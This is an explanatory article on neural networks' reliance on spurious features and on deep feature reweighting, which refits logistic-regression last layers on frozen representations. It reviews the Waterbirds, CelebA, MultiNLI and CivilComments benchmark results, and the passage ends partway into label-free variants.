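# Reducing a trained network's reliance on spurious features by refitting simple classifiers on its frozen representation

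## Shortcuts, frozen features and worst-group accuracy

A neural network trained to classify inputs will use whatever predicts the class in its training data, including regularities that hold only in that data. Most photographs of cows also show grass, for example, so a network can do well on them by responding to the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a decision rule a shortcut. It works on test data that resemble the training data but fails when the data change, such as when the cow stands on a beach. The paper also describes a more worrying case, in which a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia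 rate.

One family of methods for reducing reliance on spurious features leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a small classifier, usually by logistic regression, on the vectors the network computes for its inputs. Some versions use k-means clustering or a nearest-neighbour vote instead of logistic regression, or before it.

Many experiments on such repairs use a dataset named Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, which let them set how often bird and background agree. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so there are four kinds of image:

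- 3,498 landbirds on land
- 184 landbirds on water
- 56 waterbirds on land
- 1,057 waterbirds on water

These four counts add up to the 4,795 training images that Sagawa and colleagues report, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the same counts. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses the same data but prints the counts in the wrong order, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group.

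On data in these proportions, a classifier that responds only to the background is right 95.0% of the time (4,555 of 4,795) but wrong about every waterbird on land. Those 56 images make up 1.2% of the set, so misclassifying all of them lowers average accuracy by little more than a percentage point.

Trained networks fall somewhere between this caricature and a proper bird classifier, and average accuracy is a poor guide to where. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in three ways that all minimise average loss. When trained to convergence, the network had 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst kind of image. With a far stronger penalty on large weights, it had 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst kind, and after a single pass through the data, 93.8% and 6.7%. Average accuracy varied by 3.5 points across the three runs, while accuracy on the worst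 kind of image varied by more than 53.

The weighting used to compute that average adds to the effect. In the Waterbirds test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background-only classifier would get half of the images right. But Sagawa and colleagues, followed by Kirichenko and colleagues, weight the accuracy on each combination of class and background by its share of the training set, which raises the same classifier's score to 95%.

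### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The shape of the bird is a core feature because it determines the label wherever the model is used. The background is a spurious feature, which means it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls such features spurious because they and their correlations with the label tend to change when real-world data shift. A person has to decide what the classifier should respond to, because the pixels alone don't show which features are spurious. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature.

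A group consists of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds therefore has four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are minority groups. They are rare in training, and their backgrounds point to the wrong class. A group label is an annotation of an example's group.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups. Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups, $D_g$ for the test examples in group $g$, and $f(x)$ for the class that the model predicts for input $x$. Then, as Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, define it in essence,

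$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The size of a group has no effect on its weight here, which is the point of the measure. The price is that somebody must have annotated the test set with group labels. A test set drawn at random from the same source as the training set is no substitute, since Geirhos and colleagues show that several rules can pass such a test equally well. In their toy example, stars and moons differ in shape, but also in where they sit in the image and in how many white pixels they have, and accuracy on similar images cannot separate a rule based on shape from a rule based on position.

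Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, because the group with the lowest accuracy is often small. CelebA, a dataset of faces, has only 180 test images in its rarest group, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. For a model with 47.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points from sampling alone, so a difference of a point or two between methods on this dataset is little evidence that one is better.

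### Four benchmark datasets

Besides Waterbirds, three datasets recur throughout this literature.

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence are the spurious feature, because they often accompany contradiction. The rarest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, contains pairs whose second sentence follows from the first but includes a negation word.

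In CivilComments, the classifier must label online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. In the four-group version, the rarest group is toxic comments that mention no identity, which make up 12,731 of the 269,038 comments.

Hill and colleagues give the full breakdown:

| Dataset | Class | Spurious feature | Training examples | Share of training | Validation examples |
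|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 |
| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 |
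| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 |
| | not toxic | identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 |
| | toxic | no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 |
| | toxic | identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 |
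| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 |
| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 |

The four shortcuts differ a good deal in strength. In the Waterbirds training set, 98% of the birds on land are landbirds and 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, so the background alone usually predicts the type of bird. In MultiNLI, a negation raises the share of contradictions from 30% to 76%. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, but "not blond" is still the better guess for women. In CivilComments, the mention of an identity raises the share of toxic comments only from 8% to 16%, so it could change the prediction for a borderline comment but could not determine a prediction by itself.

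The Waterbirds validation set is much better balanced than the training set, with waterbirds on land making up 11% of its images compared with 1.2% in training. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it on purpose and warned that in practice a validation set would usually be as skewed as the training data. A new classifier fitted on the Waterbirds validation set therefore has an advantage that it would lack elsewhere.

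CivilComments has two versions. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that distributes it, annotates eight identities separately (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Pairing each identity with the two classes gives 16 groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy among them. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The version in the table merges all eight identities into a single yes-or-no feature, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

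After standard training, which minimises the average loss on the training set (the papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), Kirichenko and colleagues measured these gaps in 2022:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 65.9% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% |

Their Waterbirds figure is about 15 points higher than the 60.0% Sagawa and colleagues reported for the same kind of network. Because baselines vary this much with training details, an improved figure is meaningful mainly in comparison with the baseline from the same study.

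Newer and larger models still have this problem. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. When two models differed only in size, the larger one scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition. But its worst-group accuracy was on average 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures with two shortcuts at once. The amount and quality of training data predicted worst-group accuracy more reliably than model size did.

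### Backbone, frozen features and last layer

A typical classification network has two parts. The backbone $\phi$ turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$ of $d$ numbers. The last layer is a linear classifier that maps this vector to one score per class,

$$s_c(x)=w_c^\top\phi(x)+b_c,$$

and the network predicts the class with the highest score. For a ResNet-50, $d$ is 2,048. If the weights of the backbone stay fixed, its outputs are frozen features: one can compute them once for every example, store them, and treat them from then on as an ordinary table of numbers.

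The backbone may come from standard training on the task itself or from general training on other data. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, used four: a ResNet-50 with standard training, CLIP (trained on pairs of images and texts), DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) and a vision transformer trained on the labelled images of ImageNet. They fitted last layers on each backbone's frozen features for Waterbirds and for CelebA. When they used standard training for this layer, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across the eight combinations. So a modern backbone can help, but a last layer fitted on skewed data can still rely on a shortcut.

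Last-layer retraining discards the network's last layer and fits a new one on the frozen features of held-out examples, which were not used to train the backbone. The examples are held out because the backbone's features separate the classes better on images it has already fitted than on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues' converged Waterbirds network, for example, classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, but misclassified 40% of the worst group at test time. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on held-out data works significantly better than reusing the training set.

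### Logistic regression, k-means and nearest neighbours

Write $z_i=\phi(x_i)$ for the frozen features of example $i$, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. Logistic regression looks for a weight vector $w$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i w^\top z_i}\right)+\tau\lVert w\rVert_2^2 .$$

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, where they call a linear model on top of a network's features a linear probe. An example adds almost nothing to the first term if its score $w^\top z_i$ is large and has the right sign, and it adds more as the score moves in the wrong direction. The second term, an L2 penalty with strength $\tau$, keeps the weights small. An intercept, omitted here, is usually not penalised. For $\tau>0$ the loss has a single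 minimum, so the result does not depend on a random starting point.

The classifier learns the shortcut because every example counts equally in the first term. Suppose the frozen features are just two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The first identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time, and the second identifies the background, which agrees with the class 95% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent and the classes equally common. With plenty of data and a negligible penalty, logistic regression gives the bird a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$ and the background a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.9$. When the two disagree, the prediction follows the background, so the classifier is right 95% of the time overall but always wrong on the minority groups.

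Fitting the same model on data in which the background agrees with the class half of the time gives the background a weight of $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$. Accuracy is then 90% in every group. The two features are unchanged, but average accuracy on the original data falls by five percentage points and worst-group accuracy rises by ninety. Deep feature reweighting does the same with real networks by retraining the last layer on a held-out set in which all groups have equal size.

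The k-means algorithm needs no labels. It divides the examples into $k$ clusters, where $k$ is a number that the user sets in advance, by choosing cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ and an assignment $c(i)$ of each example to a cluster so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert_2^2 .$$

Starting from some initial centres, the standard procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each example to the nearest centre.
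2. Move each centre to the mean of the examples assigned to it.

Neither step can increase the sum, so the procedure converges, though possibly to a poor solution. Practitioners usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest sum. They cannot choose the number of clusters by minimizing the sum, because its minimum never rises as clusters are added and reaches zero when every example has its own cluster.

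A k-nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to fit. It stores the labelled examples, finds the $k$ stored feature vectors closest to a new vector $z$, and lets them vote:

$$\hat{y}(z)=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{i\in N_k(z)}\mathbf{1}[y_i=c],$$

where $N_k(z)$ is the set of those neighbours. Here $k$ is the number of neighbours and has nothing to do with the number of clusters in k-means. With one neighbour the prediction copies the label of the closest stored example. If all stored examples vote, every input gets the most common class, which on the Waterbirds training set is "landbird".

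These algorithms serve two purposes. The first is to predict the class, which logistic regression does in last-layer retraining and a nearest-neighbour vote can also do. The second is to find or correct the examples used to fit another classifier. When group labels are missing, one can balance k-means clusters instead of groups. A neighbour vote can flag examples whose label disagrees with the labels around them, and logistic regression can predict the background instead of the bird.

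In this second role the algorithm may be wrong about many individual examples and still be useful, as long as it makes the data better balanced or cleaner. It can also do harm. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels. Any method that searches for unusual examples will have trouble distinguishing a landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" from one of the 56 real waterbirds on land. Giving such examples more weight will amplify the labeling error, and removing them may throw out the minority group.

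### Why leave the backbone alone

The plainest reason to refit only the last layer is that it takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues did it on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor, after one pass to extract the features. The main alternative at the time was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the whole network to minimise the loss of its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with it, but it needs group labels for the entire training set and several full training runs to find good settings.

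The limited supply of data is another reason to refit only the last layer. The smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a subset with equal groups has at most 532. That is very little for adjusting the millions of weights in a ResNet-50, but more reasonable for a linear classifier with about two thousand. Refitting only the last layer is also more stable. Hill and colleagues report that some common ways of balancing the classes badly damage worst-group accuracy when applied while training the whole network, and that a linear classifier on fixed features does not have this instability.

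Outsiders often can't repeat a backbone's training with the groups balanced, because the developer published the weights but kept the training data, as OpenAI did with the 400 million image-text pairs behind the original CLIP. They can still use the model to compute features.

A new classifier cannot recover information that the backbone has discarded. If two inputs have the same feature vector, any classifier on top of the backbone assigns them the same output, whatever data it was trained on. Logistic regression is more limited still, because it can use a core feature only to the extent that a weighted sum of the frozen features expresses it. A nearest-neighbour vote can produce curved boundaries, but it depends on distances. If the background accounts for most of the distance between two images, the nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land will mostly be landbirds.

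Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer had a limited effect when they tried to make an ImageNet network classify objects by shape instead of texture. They used test images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counted how often the prediction matched the shape. The original network's predictions did so 21.4% of the time. A new last layer, fitted on images with their normal textures removed, raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same images gave 81.4%.

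Last-layer retraining therefore assumes that standard training has already put the core feature into the frozen features, and that the problem is mainly how the last layer weights them. This assumption mostly holds on the usual benchmarks, but Hill and colleagues write that it has no substantial theoretical justification so far.

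## Logistic regression on a group-balanced held-out set

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR) in 2022, when most methods for raising worst-group accuracy changed how the whole network was trained. They argued that the frozen representation usually already contains the core feature, so only the last layer needs correcting.

### A worked example with two features

The earlier example with two frozen features can be worked out in full. The bird feature $z_1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time and the background feature $z_2$ 95% of the time, independently given the label. Out of 1,000 examples, the expected counts are:

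| | Background agrees with label | Background disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Bird feature agrees with label | 855 | 45 |
| Bird feature disagrees with label | 95 | 5 |

The minority groups are the 50 examples in the right-hand column. Because the features are independent given the label, Bayes' rule turns the log-odds of "waterbird" into a sum with one term per feature:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid z_1,z_2)}{P(y=-1\mid z_1,z_2)}=z_1\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+z_2\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.20\,z_1+2.94\,z_2 .$$

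Logistic regression has exactly this form, so its weights approach 2.20 and 2.94. If both features point to a waterbird, the score is 5.14, a probability of 99.4%. If the bird feature points to a waterbird and the background to a landbird, the score is $-0.75$, a probability of 32%. The classifier therefore follows the background whenever the two features conflict, and it gets all 950 examples in the left-hand column right and all 50 in the right-hand column wrong. Following the background gives fewer errors on these examples than following the bird feature, because the background is right in 95 of the 140 examples where they conflict.

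We can balance the groups by keeping the 50 minority examples and drawing 50 of the other 950, with equal numbers from each class. The background's weight then falls to zero and the bird's stays at 2.20, so the new classifier scores 90% in every group. On the original 1,000 examples, it gets 900 right instead of 950.

This example does not need exact balance. Once the background agrees with the label less than 90% of the time, its weight drops below the bird's and the predictions flip. At 85% agreement, for instance, the background weight is 1.73 and accuracy is already 90% in every group. Features in real networks take continuous values, so the change there should be more gradual.

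A sum of two terms also describes a real network fairly well. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a network trained on Waterbirds the full images, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background.

### What the backbone has learned

The example assumes that the frozen representation contains a bird feature that can be reweighted. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it on the ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey did little better on the grey images, at 95.5%. Even a network trained without any minority examples, which scored 38.4% on the ordinary images, reached 94% on the grey ones.

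They tested the limits of this result on artificial images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious feature. The bottom half determined the class and was harder to recognise: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always agreed with the class in training, the network ignored the bottom half and had 0% worst-group accuracy. Logistic regression on the frozen features of a balanced held-out set still recovered the class with high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

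A control experiment makes this less impressive for perfect correlations. A backbone trained on the 0s and 1s alone did not need any information about the bottom half for its task, but a new last layer on its features reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. With a perfect correlation, the original backbones clearly beat this control only on digits, at about 99%, and did about as well as the control on clothes and vehicles. With 99% or 95% agreement, they beat it on all three tasks, so one exception in a hundred training images was enough to make the network learn something about the bottom half.

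A similar experiment with coloured digits shows the effect of the correlation's strength. When the colour agreed with the class in 95% of the training examples, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. At 99.5% agreement, the new layer raised it from 0% to 80.4%. The same small network reached 94.5% when trained without any correlation between colour and class.

### The procedure step by step

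For the benchmark datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues did the following:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set in the standard way, without group labels. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for text.
2. Run every example through the backbone once and store its feature vector.
3. Take the validation set as the held-out set. Keep all examples of its smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the other groups.
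4. Standardise each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one, using the means and deviations of this balanced subset.
5. Fit logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
6. Choose the strength of the penalty. For each of seven candidate values, fit on one half of the validation set and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half.
7. With the best value, go back to the full validation set, repeat steps 3 to 5 on ten random balanced subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

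In step 5, the term $\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$ replaces the L2 penalty in the logistic regression loss given earlier. This L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero because it pushes equally hard on weights of any size, while an L2 penalty barely affects weights that are already small. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it because they had so few examples. A balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set has 532 images, each with 2,048 features. With more features than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling perfectly, including by using features that match the labels by chance. Worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA without the L1 penalty, and 92.9% and 88.3% with it.

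Averaging classifiers fit on different balanced subsets uses data that a single subset leaves out. On CelebA, the smallest validation group has 182 images, so a balanced subset contains 728 of the 19,867 available, or less than 4%. Each new draw includes different images from the larger groups. The score is linear in the weights, so averaging the ten classifiers' weights is the same as averaging their scores. On CelebA, a single classifier reached about 85% worst-group accuracy and an average of three reached 88.6%, with little further gain from averaging more.

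Sampling each group equally often during training makes it possible to keep the whole validation set instead of discarding data. This approach did much worse than DFR on CelebA (67.7% against 88.3%) and somewhat worse on Waterbirds (89.2% against 92.9%). The two procedures also used different optimisers and penalties, so sampling may not explain the whole gap. But Hill and colleagues later compared balancing methods directly, and on CelebA subsampling again consistently beat both repeated sampling and larger loss weights. A plausible reason is that equal sampling shows the classifier each of the 182 blond men about 47 times as often as each non-blond woman, so the classifier can fit those particular men instead of learning what blond men have in common.

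### Results on the four benchmarks

The original comparison with standard training and group DRO came out as follows. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
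| CivilComments (16 groups) | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points over standard training. It came within two points of group DRO on three datasets and fell three points short on MultiNLI. Average accuracy dropped by 4 to 5 points on three datasets and by less than one on MultiNLI. Some loss is expected, as in the two-feature example, because these averages weight each group by its share of the skewed training set, where the shortcut helps.

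Group DRO had group labels for the whole training set and used the validation set only to choose its settings, whereas DFR had no group labels for the training set and fitted its last layer on the validation set. A fairer comparison is with Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses the same validation labels to guess the groups of the training examples and then trains a full network. It scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. DFR and Spread Spurious Attribute each scored higher on two of the four datasets, but DFR used the validation labels to fit a logistic regression instead of training a full network.

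Refitting more of the network on the same balanced data did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues reinitialised progressively larger parts of the ResNet-50 and trained them on the balanced validation examples:

| Part trained anew | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last residual block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
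| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The bottom row is at a disadvantage because a few hundred images are too few to train a large network from scratch. Starting from ImageNet weights and fine-tuning the whole network on the balanced images gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, still about four points below DFR on both.

DFR's worst-group accuracy also depended little on that of the original network. When standard training used a stronger penalty on the network's weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 24.1%, but fitting a new last layer raised it to 88.0%. Pretraining mattered much more. When the ResNet-50 was trained from random weights on only the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, DFR reached 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining.

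### Why held-out examples work better

A balanced subset of the training set would be more convenient because it requires no extra data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this and a variant in which they removed the minority groups from the backbone's training data and used them only for the last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Backbone trained on | Last layer fitted on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
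|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | Balanced training subset | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Full training set | Balanced validation subset | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training set without minority groups | Balanced training subset | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Refitting on reused training examples did worse than refitting on the validation set for every dataset, and on CivilComments it gained only two points over standard training. The number of examples can't explain this, because the CelebA training set has 1,387 blond men and the validation set only 182, yet refitting on the new validation examples scored nearly eight points higher.

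Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to a difference in feature vectors between examples the backbone has already fitted and new examples from the same group. In a two-dimensional projection of the Waterbirds features, minority-group examples from the reused training data lay in a different place from test examples of the same groups, while held-out minority examples had the same distribution as the test examples.

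An exaggerated version of the two-feature example shows the problem with refitting on the backbone's training examples. Add a third feature, produced by memorisation, that equals the label on every one of those examples but is random on new ones. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, logistic regression refitted on the training examples puts all its weight on this feature, even if the groups are balanced. The classifier is then right half of the time on new examples. Fitting it on balanced held-out examples instead gives the third feature and the background a weight of zero, because neither predicts the label there, and leaves the bird feature's weight at 2.20.

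The bottom row of the table supports this account. In that row, the backbone had never seen a minority example, so the minority features it produced in the second stage were like those at test time. This setup beat ordinary reuse on three datasets and matched it on Waterbirds, even though the backbone had learned from less varied data. On CelebA it did slightly better than fitting on the validation set, probably because it had many more blond men to fit on. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend collecting a group-balanced validation set and using it both to choose the penalty and to fit the last layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise advises setting the data aside before training the network, and warns that very few minority examples may then be available.

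### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

Each benchmark has a single known shortcut and a few groups. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on networks trained on ImageNet, which has no group labels. They replaced the balanced subset with altered images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the class.

To study reliance on backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and includes a version with each object pasted onto a random background. A last layer fitted on 45,000 ordinary images had 92% accuracy on objects against black, but misleading random backgrounds lowered this to 86%. They then fitted new last layers on images with random backgrounds, either alone or mixed with ordinary ones. Because they had so much data, they used an L2 penalty without tuning it.

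They gave each test object seven different backgrounds and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. This happened for 87.5% of the images with the ordinary last layer, 92.4% with the one fitted on random backgrounds and 93.1% with the one fitted on the mixture. On images with random backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% with the ordinary layer to 11.2% with the random-background layer and 11.7% with the mixture layer, so most of these errors remained. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped slightly with the mixture, which makes sense because backgrounds are informative there.

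The texture test described earlier had a higher price. With the last layer fitted only on images without their normal textures, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Fitting on a mixture of altered and ordinary images was a better compromise:

| Network | Predictions that match shape | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
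| New last layer, mixture | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network trained on mixture | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. On ImageNet-R, the new last layer gave most of the benefit of full training, but on ImageNet-C it gave little of it. Classifying damaged images well seems to require features that the original backbone did not have.

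### Better training or better features?

Group DRO had a much higher worst-group accuracy than standard training, and many researchers assumed that it learned better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to test this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with both methods, then replaced the last layer of each using the same balanced validation data. If group DRO produced better features, its networks should still have had higher worst-group accuracy after this step.

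| Dataset | Standard training | Standard training, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

FMOW is a set of satellite images of 62 types of buildings and land use, grouped into five world regions. The group DRO figures come from the training checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

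Before DFR, group DRO led standard training by as much as 47 points. After DFR, the two methods were within two points of each other on every dataset, and standard training was ahead on two of the five. DFR did not improve the best group DRO networks except on FMOW, where the validation images come from the same later years as the test images and so help the last layer adapt to the change over time. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that group DRO succeeds mainly by finding a better last layer, but the experiment shows this only for information that a linear classifier can extract.

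The base model made a bigger difference. The experiments covered 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMOW and a chest X-ray dataset, with varying architectures and pretraining. On the first three datasets, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with the network's average accuracy before it. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and then on the standard version, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. A smaller ConvNeXt reached 50.6% on FMOW. These were the best results reported on the three datasets at the time. Vision transformers showed no clear advantage over convolutional networks.

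The Waterbirds figure is weaker evidence about learning from skewed data than it seems. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer on the features of a ConvNeXt Large pretrained only on the larger ImageNet, and it scored 94.0%. Training the backbone on Waterbirds first gave 94.3%. The larger ImageNet's classes include many of the same kinds of birds, so the backbone could already tell them apart. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advised against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features. Training on the task mattered more on CelebA, where the best result was 88.3% without it and 92.2% with it.

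DFR does not suit the chest X-ray task, which is to detect a collapsed lung. The shortcut is a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition. The data contain no healthy patients with a drain, so the groups cannot all be balanced. Ignoring the drain altogether would also be undesirable, since the aim is to recognise the disease in patients who have not yet been treated. Fitting logistic regression on the whole validation set without balancing instead raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the harder group of sick patients only from 0.688 to 0.716. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

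### A reference point for later work

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using DFR mainly as a baseline for other methods. Hill and colleagues describe it as an idealised form of last-layer retraining. Their experiments vary the ratio of minority to majority examples in the held-out set, and DFR is the case where the ratio is one. Equal groups were not best on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached one. They cite Qiao and colleagues (2025), who found that the best mixture for that dataset contains more majority examples.

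Holstege and colleagues use DFR as one of three baselines for their own method, which transforms the features before the fit. They keep the ten balanced subsets but replace the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty. They also use a different Waterbirds validation split, which is as skewed as the training set. Its smallest group has 13 images instead of 133, so a balanced subset has 52 images instead of 532. Hill and colleagues instead hold out a fifth of the Waterbirds training set, which would contain about 11 waterbirds on land. Results for DFR on Waterbirds can therefore be based on quite different amounts of minority data, and the original 92.9% used an unusually large amount.

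DFR still requires group labels for the held-out set. Hill and colleagues expect DFR's worst-group accuracy to be an upper limit for last-layer retraining without such labels, because the gains in their experiments depended on how much the held-out set improved the balance between groups.

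## Retraining the last layer without group labels

Deep feature reweighting requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and annotate it for every held-out example. Class labels are easier to get because standard training already needs them. In 2023, researchers proposed three ways to fit the new last layer without group labels: balancing the classes instead of the groups, giving more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong, and selecting examples on which two versions of the network disagree.

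### Balancing only the classes

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, used their own version of DFR but sampled equally from each class instead of each group. They fitted the new last layer on half the validation set. For comparison, they trained whole networks with balanced classes on the training and held-out data combined. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

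| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (4 groups) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New last layer, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

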